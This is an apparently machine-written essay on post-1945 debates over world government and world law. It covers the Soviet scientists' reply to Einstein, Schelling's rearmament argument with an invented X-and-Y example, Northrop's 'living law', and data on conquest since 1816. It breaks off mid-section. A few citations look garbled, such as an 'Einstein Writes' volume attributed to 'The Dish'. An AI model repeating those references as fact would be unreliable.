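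The four men praised Einstein's motives but rejected his proposal. They argued that large capitalist companies wanted markets and raw materials all over the world, and that a world government would remove the national independence that stood in their way. They said this government would look democratic, but the same companies would control it because money decided elections in capitalist countries. In their view, Einstein was asking colonial peoples to give up independence just as they were finally winning it. They added that the Soviet Union had defended its own independence against foreign armies after its revolution and did not intend to surrender it.

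Nobody could publish on such a subject in Stalin's Soviet Union without official approval, so the letter is better evidence of the government's position than of the four signatories' private views.

Einstein agreed with his critics that a socialist economy had advantages, but he denied that capitalism was the source of all political evils and warned that socialism alone would not cure them. He thought it inconsistent that his critics hated anarchy in economic life yet defended it in international politics, where unlimited sovereignty left each country the right to pursue its aims by war. He said he supported world government because he saw no other way to remove the danger.

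This is a good answer to the theory that capitalism causes war, but it does less to reassure a government that expects to lose every important vote. The United Nations had 57 members at the end of 1947, and the Soviet Union could count on about half a dozen votes, including its own and those of Ukraine and Byelorussia. If seats had been allotted by population, it would have held about 7% of them. Einstein had tried to limit what a majority could do by confining the world government to security, but security included inspection and armed force, the powers that Stalin's government had most reason to fear in the hands of others.

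The charge that Einstein was providing cover for American dominance was unfair to him. In a letter of 1 June 1948, Einstein (1948) warned that the United States was heading for a conflict with the Soviet Union that would be "both unnecessary and disastrous", and he criticised Washington for refusing direct talks. But his proposal could still have served American interests, whatever his intentions, and Soviet leaders had to consider who would control the new government once it was established.

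The United States would also have feared being outvoted in an assembly where its opponents held the majority, so the fear does not depend on communism. Any state strong enough to protect itself has a reason to stay out if it expects to be in a permanent minority. If it stays out, the remaining members have formed an alliance, and the law is no longer universal.

### Arresting a great power

Suppose, though, that every great power joined. Somebody would still have to act when one of them broke the law.

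The American founders argued about a smaller version of this problem in the 1780s. Under their first constitution, Congress could make demands of the states but had no practical way to enforce them short of sending an army. James Madison called a government over governments a mistake in theory and a cause of violence in practice. Speer cites this passage, from *Federalist* No. 20, to show that Morgenthau misunderstood federalism, since a federation can arrest the people responsible instead of punishing a whole state.

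Federal enforcement works well when the state government stands aside, and it can work even when the state resists. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a white high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower sent about a thousand paratroopers and put the Guard under federal command. The students went to class and there was no battle.

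For a world authority, trying to arrest a president who had his country behind him would be much more like the Union's fight against the Confederacy in 1861 than the federal government's confrontation with Arkansas in 1957. Arkansas had about 1% of the American population. The eleven Confederate states had nine million of the country's 31 million people in 1861, and about 3.5 million of the nine million were slaves. The Union needed four years to defeat the Confederacy, and at least 620,000 soldiers died on the two sides. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the United States alone produced more than a quarter of the world's output in 1950.

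Smaller members might also decline to help. In his letter to Einstein in late 1947, Russell predicted that without leadership the minor powers would be "too frightened to do anything". If they needed a great power to lead them, the authority would depend on one great power to discipline another, as the Security Council already did. Clark and Sohn's Peace Force would have avoided this dependence by having its own troops, but it would have needed enough of them to win a major war.

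A common government does not abolish war among its own citizens. In *A Study of War* (1942), the American political scientist Quincy Wright counted 278 wars between 1480 and 1941 and classed 78 of them (28%) as civil wars, even though governments grew steadily stronger during those centuries. In a 1947 passage reproduced in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), Einstein named "possible civil war" as one of the risks of forbidding members of a world government to secede. He thought world government was certain to come, and that the question was how much loss people would allow in bringing it about.

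Morgenthau and others cited the American Civil War as a warning to federalists. But Speer argued in a footnote that the war had not invalidated the American experiment, and that it was hard to imagine a better example of a government using force to unite people whom everything else divided.

He was right that a federation can survive a civil war and become stronger afterwards. But the federalists were proposing a world government to prevent atomic war. If a great power rebelled with atomic weapons, the authority could win and still suffer the catastrophe it had been set up to avoid. Universal law therefore could not guarantee safety, though it might still reduce the danger a great deal, since most countries go for generations without a civil war. The federalists also argued that a rebel government could not fight an atomic war if the authority had already taken away its bombs.

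### Schelling on rearmament

Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, thought this answer did not account for how quickly a disarmed country could rearm. He belonged to a group of strategists who wanted to make deterrence, the threat of retaliation, safer rather than abolish it. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960) described a new approach to arms control that treated deterrence as "the keystone of our security policy" and sought to enhance each side's ability to retaliate. The article appeared in *Arms Control* (1960), the same issue of the journal *Daedalus* as Sohn's article on adjudication and enforcement.

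Two years later, in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", Schelling imagined that the great powers had scrapped their weapons and asked what their governments would do in a serious quarrel.

Schelling began by arguing that nothing short of "universal brain surgery" could make people forget how to build weapons. Time had made a similar point in 1945, reporting that the only atomic "secret" was the manufacturing process and that scientists had shown it could not stay secret for long. Schelling concluded that if war broke out between disarmed countries, they would rearm as they fought. In 1939 the United States had almost none of the munitions it would use in the Second World War, and this lack of weapons delayed its part in the fighting but did not prevent it.

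A disarmed country therefore still has military strength in its factories, engineers, stocks of material and civil aircraft. Rival countries must compare how fast each could turn these into weapons. In a crisis, a government that fears war has a reason to rearm, and its rival has a reason to start first. If the first to rearm could destroy the other's factories, a small lead might decide the war.

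An invented example shows how small the lead could be. Two former nuclear powers, X and Y, have no bombs. Each has four plants that could make them, and each knows where the other's plants are. A country that decides to rearm needs 90 days to make its first bomb, and then makes one every three days. One bomb, dropped from a converted airliner, destroys one plant. During a crisis, Y starts rearming. X finds out ten days later and starts too.

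| Day | Bombs Y has made | Bombs X has made |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (starts rearming) | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 (starts rearming) |
| 90 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 |

On day 99 Y can destroy all four of X's plants, and X has nothing to retaliate with. Y may have started only as a precaution, but X cannot know this, and once Y is ahead it has a strong reason to use its advantage before day 100. Both governments can work this out before the crisis begins, so each wants to start first.

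Now suppose that X secretly kept six bombs when it disarmed. On day 10, 80 days before Y can make its first bomb, X can decide the outcome by destroying all of Y's plants and threatening Y's cities with the two bombs it has left.

If countries X and Y had each hidden six bombs, neither could safely attack, because it could not find the other's bombs. They would again depend on deterrence, but it would work poorly, because X would be deterred only if it believed that Y had hidden bombs, and Y could not tell X about them without admitting that it had broken the treaty.

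The danger also depends on how the countries disarm. If each had twelve scattered plants instead of four, and everything else were the same, Y would not have twelve bombs until day 123. By then X would have eight of its own, and an attack would no longer be safe. Schelling thought disarmament planners should consider this kind of stability. They would need to arrange disarmament so that a head start gave little advantage and neither rival could destroy the other's capacity to rearm. The threat to rearm could then deter an attack much as missiles did.

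A world police force could try to stop the race by intervening on day 10. Schelling argued that a force stronger than any combination of national armies would effectively be a world government, and that calling the arrangement "disarmament" was like calling the American Constitution a treaty on currency and trade. He then asked how such a force would deal with a former nuclear power that had begun to rearm. It might invade, bomb the plants or threaten reprisals, but any of these would be an act of war if used against a large country. He also mentioned a force that would instead use detectives with pistols to arrest individuals, but he did not pursue the idea.

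*Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, a hostile assessment of Schelling's work in the socialist magazine *Dissent*, criticized his later books for moving from academic theory into practical policy and for treating alternatives such as general disarmament with disdain. Schelling had drawn on bargaining experiments with volunteers. The psychologist Morton Deutsch had run similar experiments, in which he induced something close to real hostility among the volunteers, and had tentatively reached the opposite conclusions. The critic asked why anyone should believe one set of experiments and not the other.

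That is a reasonable complaint about the experiments, but the argument about rearmament does not depend on them. It depends only on the facts that engineers remember how to build bombs and that building them takes time. Deutsch's results also do little to support the case for disarmament, since they suggested that hostile rivals might struggle to reach any lasting understanding.

Disarmers have a better reply, which is that rearmament takes time. In 1962 an intercontinental missile needed about half an hour to reach its target. In the example above, the world has 90 days to hold inspections, hear a case in court or replace a reckless prime minister, and a faulty radar cannot start a nuclear war. These could be large benefits even if a race to rearm remained possible.

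Schelling's argument still refutes the idea that law could replace deterrence. Peace in a disarmed world would still depend on each country's fear of what the others could build, and a world authority could keep its monopoly only by threatening anyone who challenged it. The argument also weakens the claim that *only* a world authority can prevent atomic war. If deterrence could keep the peace between disarmed rivals, federalists must explain why it could not do so between armed ones. They could cite the half-hour warning and the risk of accidents, but governments might reduce these problems without a common government.

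### Who would restrain the authority?

Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) rejected a single world monarchy. Kant thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a "soulless despotism" would end in anarchy. He preferred a league of separate states.

World federalists usually presented their plan as the alternative to such an empire. According to *Toward A Federal World* (1939), an essay from the month the Second World War began, there were only two ways to escape the wars of sovereign governments. Either a single government could dominate the world, as Alexander, Caesar and others had tried to do over three thousand years, or the world could form a federation.

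James Burnham, an American writer and former Trotskyist, argued in *The Struggle for the World* (Burnham, 1947) that somebody had to control atomic weapons and that nations would not form a world government voluntarily in time. He concluded that the likely outcome was either a communist empire or an American one, and he wanted the United States to make sure that it was American. Einstein similarly wrote that a world government that came out of another war would rest on the victor's military power, and that only the permanent militarisation of humanity could maintain it.

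Federalists proposed to give the authority a short list of powers, have voters elect its assembly, let courts hear complaints against it, and mix its troops so that no nation controlled them. Modern federations have versions of all these safeguards, and in many countries they have worked for a long time.

It may be hard to keep the list short, however. *Problem of World Government*, a critical comment by an international lawyer, argues that a superstate would logically have to take up the case of every injured person, whatever his nationality, as his own government would have done before. This does not necessarily follow, because a constitution can deny a government that role. But a world court that tried individuals for secret weapons work would need to protect witnesses from their own governments, and that alone would involve it in domestic policing.

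The plan also left out a safeguard that mattered to the American founders. In *Federalist* No. 46, Madison answered fears of federal tyranny by comparing the forces on each side. The largest army the country could support would have 25,000 or 30,000 men, and it would face nearly half a million armed citizens under the command of their state governments. Clark and Sohn's plan would have left no such reserve, because its purpose was complete national disarmament. An authority strong enough to stop a great power from rearming could also ignore its own courts, if its soldiers were willing.

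People living under a world tyranny would have no other country to flee to, and no other country could defeat it. Einstein escaped Hitler by moving to the United States in 1933, and other countries later defeated Hitler. Einstein told the Soviet scientists that every government tends to decay into tyranny, but that hardly anyone concluded from this that a country should have no government.

The reply shows that the danger of tyranny is not a decisive reason against world government. It does not show how large the danger is, and the case for an authority depends on that. Suppose, as before, that a world authority would cut the yearly risk of atomic war from 1% to 0.1%, but would also have a 0.2% chance each year of becoming a lasting tyranny. The chance of a century with neither disaster would be 0.905 × 0.819, or about 74%. That is twice the 37% chance of avoiding atomic war if the yearly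 risk stayed at 1%, but less than the 82% chance if arms control or deterrence could cut the risk to 0.2%. The comparison treats tyranny and atomic war as equally bad. Someone who thought people could eventually overthrow a tyrant would consider tyranny less bad and accept a higher risk of it to prevent a war.

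## Why were cultural differences thought to rule out a world legal order?

F. S. C. Northrop, a philosopher of science who taught at Yale Law School, agreed with the federalists that the world needed a common legal order. In *Obstacles to a World Legal Order and Their Removal* (1952), he wrote that war in an atomic age was so likely to end civilisation that no wise man would run the risk if he could avoid it. He asked why every attempt at such an order had failed even though everybody could see the danger. Niebuhr had answered that the world lacked a community. Northrop argued more specifically that the world's cultures lived by different and sometimes conflicting norms, and that a law that ignored those norms would not work.

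### Positive law and living law

Northrop took his explanation from Eugen Ehrlich, an Austrian jurist whose main book on the sociology of law came out in 1913. Ehrlich distinguished positive law from living law. Positive law consists of constitutions, statutes and the institutions that make, apply and enforce them. Living law consists of the norms most people in a community actually live by, whatever the enacted law says.

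Ehrlich taught in Bukovina, a remote Austrian province where Romanians, Ukrainians, Germans, Jews and others lived side by side. McWhinney (1987) explains in *Western and Non-Western Legal Cultures and the International Court of Justice* that the government in Vienna applied its uniform codes even to provinces that differed radically from the capital in language and customs. Under the Austrian civil code, children owned what they earned. But Ehrlich found that when a peasant's child in Bukovina went out to work, a parent collected the wages from the employer each month, and the child did not object.

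From Ehrlich's work Northrop drew a rule. Except where a dictator imposes it by force, positive law is effective only if it corresponds to the living law of the majority. Like Niebuhr, Northrop thought the police could deal with a minority who rejected the law. (Ehrlich doubted that even a dictator could make a law effective if people did not live by it.)

Northrop's American example was Prohibition, which Einstein had also mentioned as a warning. Northrop said a well-intentioned minority had put the ban on alcohol into the Constitution, and it failed because neither most Americans nor many of their moral leaders accepted it. But two-thirds of both houses of Congress passed the amendment and 46 of the 48 states eventually ratified it, so it is doubtful that only a minority wanted it. Many Americans seem to have approved of the ban and gone on drinking. This makes living law hard to identify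 in advance, because Ehrlich was interested in what people do, and votes and opinion polls record what they approve of.

The term "living law" is also loose. In *Eugen Ehrlich, Living Law, and Plural Legalities*, Nelken separates three ideas that later writers have found in it, "law beyond the law", "law without the state" and "order without law", and adds that Ehrlich was not mainly concerned with defending the rights of ethnic communities. Northrop stretched the idea considerably by applying it to whole nations and civilisations. Bukovina is an awkward case for him because a single civil code operated there for about a century above several living laws. However, an emperor's officials backed that code, and the federalists wanted a world legal order without an emperor.

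### The lawyer who lost his clients

Northrop's other main example came from Francis S. Liu, a Chinese lawyer who lectured at Yale in 1947–48. Liu had passed the traditional Chinese legal examinations before taking a law degree in the United States and studying in Germany. While he was abroad, China's Nationalist government adopted a constitution and laws on the Western model. Liu returned to Shanghai, the most westernised city in the country, and began handling disputes as the new laws prescribed. His clients left him, then came back when he went back to using the traditional norms of Confucian philosophy.

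This is one man's recollection, and it has more than one explanation. In *A Philosopher's Stone*, a review of a later book by Northrop, Levy (1953) objected that expert American lawyers also try to keep their clients out of court and often advise them to settle. He asked whether this showed that they had a basically "Asian mind". Like most clients, Liu's may have wanted a quick, cheap settlement with people they would have to deal with again.

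The Shanghai merchants were also private citizens with private quarrels, whereas international law mainly governs what states do to one another. Their living law did not prevent the Chinese government, whose statutes they had not used, from later signing the UN Charter and taking a permanent seat on the Security Council. It might have mattered a great deal if the UN had tried to enforce law against individuals, for example by arresting a merchant.

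Northrop thought the advocates of world government were repeating the Nationalists' mistake on a larger scale by assuming that lawyers could write a world constitution and propagandists could then persuade people to accept it. He argued that without support in the living law of each major culture, the constitution would be useless, and peoples would not agree to entrust their values and their fate to it.

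Northrop acknowledged that this led to a paradox. The wish to stay alive is part of every people's living law, so every people has a reason to want a world legal order, but their norms conflict over what it should contain. Some students of international relations concluded that only a balance of power could keep the peace. Northrop disagreed, because living law can change. He said the Romans had moved from norms that applied only within separate families to a standard for all mankind. Roman armies also conquered much of the known world over that period, which Northrop did not mention, so Rome is a doubtful model for uniting the world by consent.

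Norms that all cultures already share are too weak a starting point for a universal living law, according to Northrop in *Naturalistic and Cultural Foundations for a More Effective International Law* (1950). The conflict between Soviet communists and American New Dealers was about the norms on which they differed, so a list of the norms they shared would not settle it. Nor is a norm good because everyone shares it, since every society the Romans knew kept slaves.

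Northrop therefore looked for a further source in natural science, because people of different cultures all live in the same natural world. He thought that the theories of Einstein and Schrödinger, properly analysed, could supply universal ethical and legal norms. It is hard to see how they could, since two governments can use physics to agree on what a bomb will do to a city, but not on who should own a factory or whether an election needs more than one candidate.

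### A Charter for rival ideologies

Northrop admitted that building a new living law would take time. In the meantime, he wanted an international law that accepted cultural differences. It would guarantee each people the right to build its law on its own values, and in return each nation would help police violations of that right.

The Austrian-born international lawyer Josef Kunz wrote in a 1955 editorial, *Pluralism of Legal and Value Systems and International Law*, that Northrop wanted to reduce the UN Charter to two main articles.

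The first article would make the pluralism of ideologies the basic principle of the UN. Each member would declare its ideology, and the UN would protect that ideology within the member's territory until the member chose to change it. Judges would have to respect it in every decision, and the chair would rule out of order any speaker who attacked it. Experts would examine each declaration. If a nation's ideology included the claim that it was the only valid standard for settling international conflicts, the nation would have to renounce that claim in writing before joining.

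Under the second article, members would submit their international conduct to the organisation. They could not use force against another state's ideology, and all would have to act together against an aggressor. Northrop hoped this would make the veto unnecessary and allow an international police force so strong that only a madman would resist it.

Kunz called the proposal "wholly Utopian". He said he had no space to refute it in detail and thought describing it was enough. But its difficulties deserve attention because the plan tries to separate the matters on which states need a common rule from those on which they can differ, as any universal law must.

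The line between domestic decisions and international obligations is hard to draw. In 1951 Iran nationalised its oil industry, which a British company had run. Iran considered this a domestic decision about its own resources, while Britain considered it a breach of an international obligation. Britain took the case to the International Court of Justice, which held in 1952 that it had no jurisdiction. Northrop's first article would seem to protect Iran, and his second to let Britain sue. A judge could not decide which article applied without taking a position on the ideological question that the Charter was meant to leave alone.

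The guarantee would also have protected governments from criticism they deserved. South Africa could have declared apartheid its ideology, and a delegate who condemned it would have been out of order. Northrop spoke of the right of a *people* to choose its values, but most South Africans had no vote. His own remark about slavery applies to apartheid too.

The police force would also have to be able to coerce a great power, and on this point Kunz's verdict seems right.

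He was too quick to dismiss the first article, because Europeans had tried something similar. In the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, the princes of the Holy Roman Empire agreed that each could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his own territory. Many of them believed that the other faith led to damnation, but the settlement prevented a general religious war in the Empire for 63 years. It broke down in 1618, partly because it had left out the Calvinists and because the two sides disagreed about its terms on church property. The Peace of Westphalia included the Calvinists in 1648.

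Northrop thought cultural differences ruled out a world constitution that imposed one culture's norms on the rest, but not all common rules. He expected communists, Hindus and Americans to keep a common rule, similar to Augsburg's, that every state must leave the others' ideologies alone.

### Does a European origin disqualify international law?

Writers on culture and law often failed to distinguish three claims: that international law is Western in origin, that people from different cultures want different rules, and that no common rules can bind them. Only the third would rule out a world legal order, and neither of the others implies it.

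Few disputed that international law came from Europe. In his other 1952 paper, "Contemporary Jurisprudence and International Law", Northrop described existing international law as the creation of "one historical portion of one living culture". Kunz quoted the remark and agreed. Theologians and Roman lawyers had shaped international law in Christian Europe, taking many of its rules from Roman private law and applying them to relations between states. The European powers did not formally admit Turkey to the "Public Law and System of Europe" until 1856.

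Governments had made agreements across religious lines before that invitation. *International Law and Global Ideological Conflict* (Wilk, 1951) traces Turkey's agreements with European powers back to one with France in 1535, and lists American treaties with Morocco in 1786 and Algiers in 1795. The parties did not need a shared religion to exchange promises about trade and prisoners.

A society can use laws that originated in another culture. Japan adopted a civil code modeled on Germany's in the 1890s, before the German code itself came into force. McWhinney argues that a society can develop borrowed law until the law has its own character, and that Japanese lawyers had done so.

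Kunz concluded that the legal and value systems of Islam, India and China were "different from, but not incompatible with" those of the non-communist West. He thought they would influence the content of international law but did not threaten its existence. He was more worried about Soviet ideology, which came from Hegel through Marx. The most dangerous division in the world of 1955 was therefore between two branches of Western thought. Because these branches disagreed despite their common origin, there is little reason to think that cultures with separate origins cannot agree.

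Kunz did not compare particular rules to support his conclusion, but called for other scholars to do so on a large scale. His conclusion is therefore an experienced lawyer's belief rather than a finding.

The European origin of international law mattered politically. Britain obtained Hong Kong by a treaty that China signed in 1842 after losing a war, and the law of the time treated the treaty as valid. A Chinese government had good reason to distrust rules that allowed this. But the objection was to what the law allowed, and a different rule about treaties signed under force could meet it.

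### Do different wishes prevent agreement?

Myres McDougal, a Yale lawyer, and Harold Lasswell, a political scientist, thought their colleagues overstated how much states agreed. In "The Identification and Appraisal of Diverse Systems of Public Order" (1959), they argued that it was a mistake to treat international law as already universal. They defined a system of public order as the values a community pursues and the institutions that protect them. They said that several such systems were competing for influence and that rival governments could use the same legal words for very different purposes.

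McDougal and Lasswell did not give up on universal law. They wanted lawyers to judge rules by whether they promoted human dignity, and to work towards a world order that promoted it. This standard probably could not be neutral in practice. In 1955 McDougal had argued that American hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific were legal. A Marshall Islander who had lived through the fallout could have appealed to human dignity to argue that they were illegal.

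Wilfred Jenks, a British lawyer at the International Labour Organization, was more hopeful. In *The Common Law of Mankind* (1958), he argued that international law could become the common law of a world community if lawyers drew its general principles from all the main legal systems, including Islamic, Hindu, Chinese and African law. Northrop's point about weak common norms is a problem for this approach. Most legal systems hold that people should keep their promises, but this does not settle whether a government must keep a promise it made under threat from a foreign fleet.

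R. P. Anand, an Indian international lawyer, studied what the newly independent states of Asia and Africa wanted. He found that they objected to particular rules of international law, not to law itself. These rules, such as those on compensation for nationalised property, favoured the former colonial powers, and the new states tried to change them through the UN. According to McWhinney, Anand suggested that Western jurists underestimated the new states' ability to rework old legal ideas for new needs. McWhinney agreed, and wondered whether some of those jurists were unconsciously irritated that the new states had adapted Western legal ideas to their own interests instead of rejecting them.

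The law of the sea shows that interests often explain countries' positions better than culture does. In the 1950s Britain and the United States wanted each coastal state to control only three nautical miles of sea, which would leave more room for their navies and fishing fleets. Many new states wanted twelve miles. Chile, Ecuador and Peru claimed 200, although all three were Catholic countries with European legal codes. Iceland and Britain came close to fighting over cod. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposed ideologies, but both wanted free passage through straits because they had large navies.

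Suppose state A has a distant-water fleet and state B has a long coast and few ships. The invented figures below show how much each state would gain or lose under a given limit compared with no agreed limit.

| Agreed limit | Gain or loss to A | Gain or loss to B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | +10 | −2 |
| 12 miles | +6 | +3 |
| 50 miles | +1 | +6 |
| 200 miles | −5 | +10 |

A prefers a limit of three miles and B prefers 200, and each would reject the other's choice. But both would be better off with a limit of 12 or 50 miles than with none. A common rule is possible whenever at least one rule leaves every party better off than no rule, even if it is nobody's first choice. A critic who claims that agreement is impossible must show that no such rule exists, and different preferences are not enough to show that.

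Agreement may still take a long time. UN conferences in 1958 and 1960 failed to settle the width of territorial waters. The 1982 convention limited it to 12 miles and gave coastal states economic rights, including control over fishing, out to 200 miles. By treating navigation and fishing separately, the negotiators agreed on a rule that most states preferred to the earlier confusion.

A state must also prefer keeping the rule to breaking it. This depends partly on whether other states can detect a violation and how they can respond, and both problems arise even between countries that share a culture.

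### Are courts a Western habit?

Northrop suggested that settling disputes by judicial decision was inherently Western, and that non-Western societies would not share the American enthusiasm for the International Court of Justice. For some years he seemed to be right, because non-Western governments largely ignored the Court.

McWhinney gives other reasons for this. The Soviet Union knew that its judges and those of its allies would always be in a minority. Many Asian and African governments were preoccupied with independence and found the General Assembly more useful than the Court. They also saw the Court as a continuation of its interwar predecessor, which had mainly served Western Europe.

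Two African states, Ethiopia and Liberia, did go to the International Court of Justice. They argued that South Africa's policy of apartheid was incompatible with the League of Nations mandate under which it governed South West Africa, now Namibia. In 1962 the judges allowed the case to proceed by eight votes to seven. By 1966 death and illness had changed which judges were sitting. They split evenly, and the Court's Australian president used his casting vote to dismiss the case. Critics called the Court a "white man's tribunal".

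After the ruling, the new states' governments took a closer interest in the election of judges, and by the early 1980s Third World states were bringing cases of their own, including Nicaragua's against the United States. If the new states had regarded courts as foreign to their cultures, the ruling would have been a good reason to abandon this one.

Japan's attitude to international adjudication changed more than once. Its government favoured adjudication in the late nineteenth century, but in 1905 an arbitral tribunal ruled against Japan over taxes on foreigners' houses in Yokohama and Kobe. The Japanese jurist Kisaburo Yokota, whom McWhinney quotes, described the attitude that followed as "negative, evasive and even antagonistic". He blamed the ruling, though he admitted that growing militarism also worked against adjudication. After its defeat in the Second World War, Japan reversed its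 position, and in 1958 it accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction with no substantial reservations.

The Japanese government probably lost its enthusiasm in 1905 because it had lost a case, since Japanese culture cannot have changed enough that year to be the reason. Japan lost another case, about Antarctic whaling, in 2014, and the next year it excluded disputes over living resources of the sea from its declaration. The United States, which has a very different legal tradition, responded in much the same way when it withdrew from compulsory jurisdiction after Nicaragua's suit.

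Only a small elite may have accepted the idea of an international court. McWhinney cites the Egyptian jurist Boutros Boutros-Ghali, who thought that the rulers behind the Arab League's early years were so influenced by Western constitutional ideas that they wrongly expected a judge to settle quarrels between Arab states. McWhinney also asked whether Japan's change of mind had reached beyond its Western-trained lawyers. He concluded that Western legal reasoning had by then become part of how Japanese judges, officials and academics thought, but he did not show that the public shared their view.

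### Can common rules bind people who do not share a concept of law?

*The Future of Law in a Multicultural World* (1971), by Adda Bozeman, a scholar of international relations at Sarah Lawrence College, made the pessimistic case most fully. Bozeman argued that law, meaning impersonal rules that bind rulers and ruled alike, was a distinctively Western idea. In her account, the societies of the Islamic world, Africa, India and China had relied more on religion, kinship, custom and personal authority. She thought that Western law had spread to these societies without changing them deeply, and that older ways of thinking would regain influence as Western power declined.

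Bozeman argued that international law came from Europe and that cultures want different rules, but she also made the much stronger claim that people in some cultures do not regard impersonal rules as binding in the way a universal legal order would require. If she was right, governments could sign the same treaty and understand it differently, and better drafting would not help.

That premise is doubtful. Levy complained that Northrop had treated Confucianism and Taoism as two versions of the same outlook, though the resemblance might be superficial. He also observed that Chinese society, after about two thousand years of similar dynastic cycles, seemed to have been changing radically over the previous century. Bozeman's broad civilisations are open to the same objections, because they also contain people who disagree and they change over time.

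Misunderstanding also depends on how a rule is written. A treaty that allows each side a hundred bombers leaves different civilisations much less room for interpretation than a ban on aggression does. But Western lawyers also had trouble agreeing among themselves on what such a ban meant. Kellogg refused to define self-defence in the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which he negotiated with France.

The Soviet Union was the hardest case for a world legal order in Northrop's time, because some of its lawyers rejected the idea of a law that stood above class and ideology. Wilk thought that Nazi and Soviet doctrines had turned the universality of international law from an accepted fact into a "debatable assumption". His notes cite the Soviet jurist Evgeny Korovin, who wrote in the 1920s that the ideas capitalist and socialist countries once shared had largely disappeared, and that the legal rules built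 on them were becoming obsolete.

Korovin nevertheless accepted that the two sides could share some law. They had common human interests, such as fighting epidemics and protecting works of art. They also needed technical rules for post, telegraphs, railways, shipping, and weights and measures, and he said older treaties on these subjects kept their full value under socialism. He treated treaties on commerce and the protection of industrial property separately because they had what he called "social content", and he did not give older ones the same standing.

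A limit on atomic weapons does not fit neatly into either of Korovin's groups. Like an epidemic, atomic war would threaten both sides whatever they believed about property. But to check that nobody was making bombs, foreign inspectors would have to enter factories and question engineers, which would affect how a closed society governed itself. Soviet and Western governments could therefore share an interest in the limit and still disagree sharply about how to enforce it.

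Ehrlich's distinction remains useful if one asks whose living law must support a rule. A postal treaty depends on postal officials forwarding foreign letters, which they can do without sharing the senders' philosophy. An arms control treaty depends on the cooperation of governments, generals and weapons engineers, and in a democracy it also needs enough public support to survive an election.

Clark and Sohn's world law would require citizens of every country to accept the authority of an assembly and courts made up mostly of foreigners. Northrop's objection to that plan is serious, because billions of people would need habits of obedience that no treaty could create. The objection is much weaker against a treaty between two governments that limits how many bombs each may own.

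## What does the record since 1945 show about law, culture and war?

The advocates and critics of world law argued mostly from single examples, such as Prohibition or the American Civil War. Researchers have since compiled lists of every war between states over two centuries, so some of the claims can be checked against data. The main source is the Correlates of War project, an academic database that began at the University of Michigan in the 1960s. Its *Territorial Change (v6)* dataset records all peaceful and violent transfers of territory involving at least one recognised state from 1816 to 2018.

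### Conquest before and after 1928

Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, law professors at Yale, used data of this kind to defend the Kellogg-Briand Pact in *The Internationalists* (2017). They argue that before the Pact, a state that claimed to have been wronged could lawfully go to war and keep the land it took. Once war was illegal, a state could still occupy land by force, but it no longer became the lawful owner.

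*Outlawing war, it actually worked*, an article in Gulf News, summarises a study of all known cases since 1816 in which a state acquired territory during a military conflict. Eighteen law students worked on the study.

| | 1816–1928 | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests per year | about 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Average state's yearly chance of being a victim | 1.33% | 0.17% |
| Territory seized per year (square miles) | 114,088 | 5,772 |

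Over a 75-year lifetime, the earlier risk adds up to about 63% and the later one to about 12%. Conquests also became smaller, averaging about 95,000 square miles each before 1928 and about 22,000 after the war.

States kept conquering territory between 1929 and 1948, but other states reversed almost all of those conquests. The reversals went back to 1928 rather than to the start of the Second World War, so China recovered Manchuria and Ethiopia regained its independence. Hathaway and Shapiro treat the 1928 date as evidence that the Pact mattered. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Japan and Italy had lost the war and the victors had good reason to strip them of their gains. The Soviet Union, which won, kept much of what it had taken. The United States, Britain and France also won but took almost nothing for themselves, which is more striking.

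In *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, published in Humanity, the historian Nicholas Mulder objects to Hathaway and Shapiro's starting date of 1816. By counting 1816–1928 as one period, he argues, they credit the Pact with a decline in conquest that happened before it was signed. Imperial powers conquered nearly nine million square kilometres in the 1880s and over seven million in the 1890s, but less than a million in the 1920s. Between March 1921 and April 1928, he finds only two seizures by force worldwide. The United States annexed Kingman Reef, a shoal in the Pacific, and Lithuania took the Klaipėda region on the Baltic, which together covered about 2,850 square kilometres.

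Mulder thinks the League of Nations deserves at least as much credit for the fall in conquest. Law would still have made the difference, though not through the Pact. But conquest had begun to fall around 1900, partly because the empires had already taken most of Africa, and war was still legal then. The law also changed gradually. Brazeal points out in *Law, War, and Four Modes of Conflict* that governments had restricted the use of war to collect debts in 1907. A critic at Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, adds that a fall in conquest does not by itself show that states had changed their minds about what war was for.

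### Seizing a little and hoping to avoid a war

Counting successful conquests also misses the attempts that failed. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, collected attempts of all sizes. He found that attempts to take whole countries had become rare, but attempts to take parts of countries remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Seizures of small, thinly populated and undefended places had not declined. His new book covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

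Before 1945, states seeking territory often started a war and then occupied a large area. They now more often seize a small area and try to avoid war, a tactic known as the *fait accompli*. In April 1982 Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, which had about 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen British marines. Argentina's generals did not expect Britain to fight for the islands, but Britain sent a fleet, and about 900 people died in the war.

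Gains this small seem a poor reason to risk a war. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of the land usually cannot explain attempts to seize it. They suggest that people often seize territory to be seen doing so, and that officers may do it to advance their careers. A court that awarded the land to its rightful owner would not satisfy that ambition.

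Altman concludes that states avoid aggression likely to start a war, rather than border changes themselves, and that conquest declined because war declined. If he is right, fear of war restrained states more than respect for the law did. But the two are hard to separate. A government may fear war because a clear rule against conquest helps its victim find allies.

In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts in Kashmir that Indian soldiers had left for the winter. India fought for weeks to recover them. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before, so even a dispute over a few mountain posts could have led to a catastrophe.

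### How long must a peace last?

There have been fewer large wars since 1945 than in the decades before, and people often call this period the "long peace". In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tried to determine whether this reflects a real change or luck. His test covers large wars between any states, not only great powers. The figures here come from his follow-up chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

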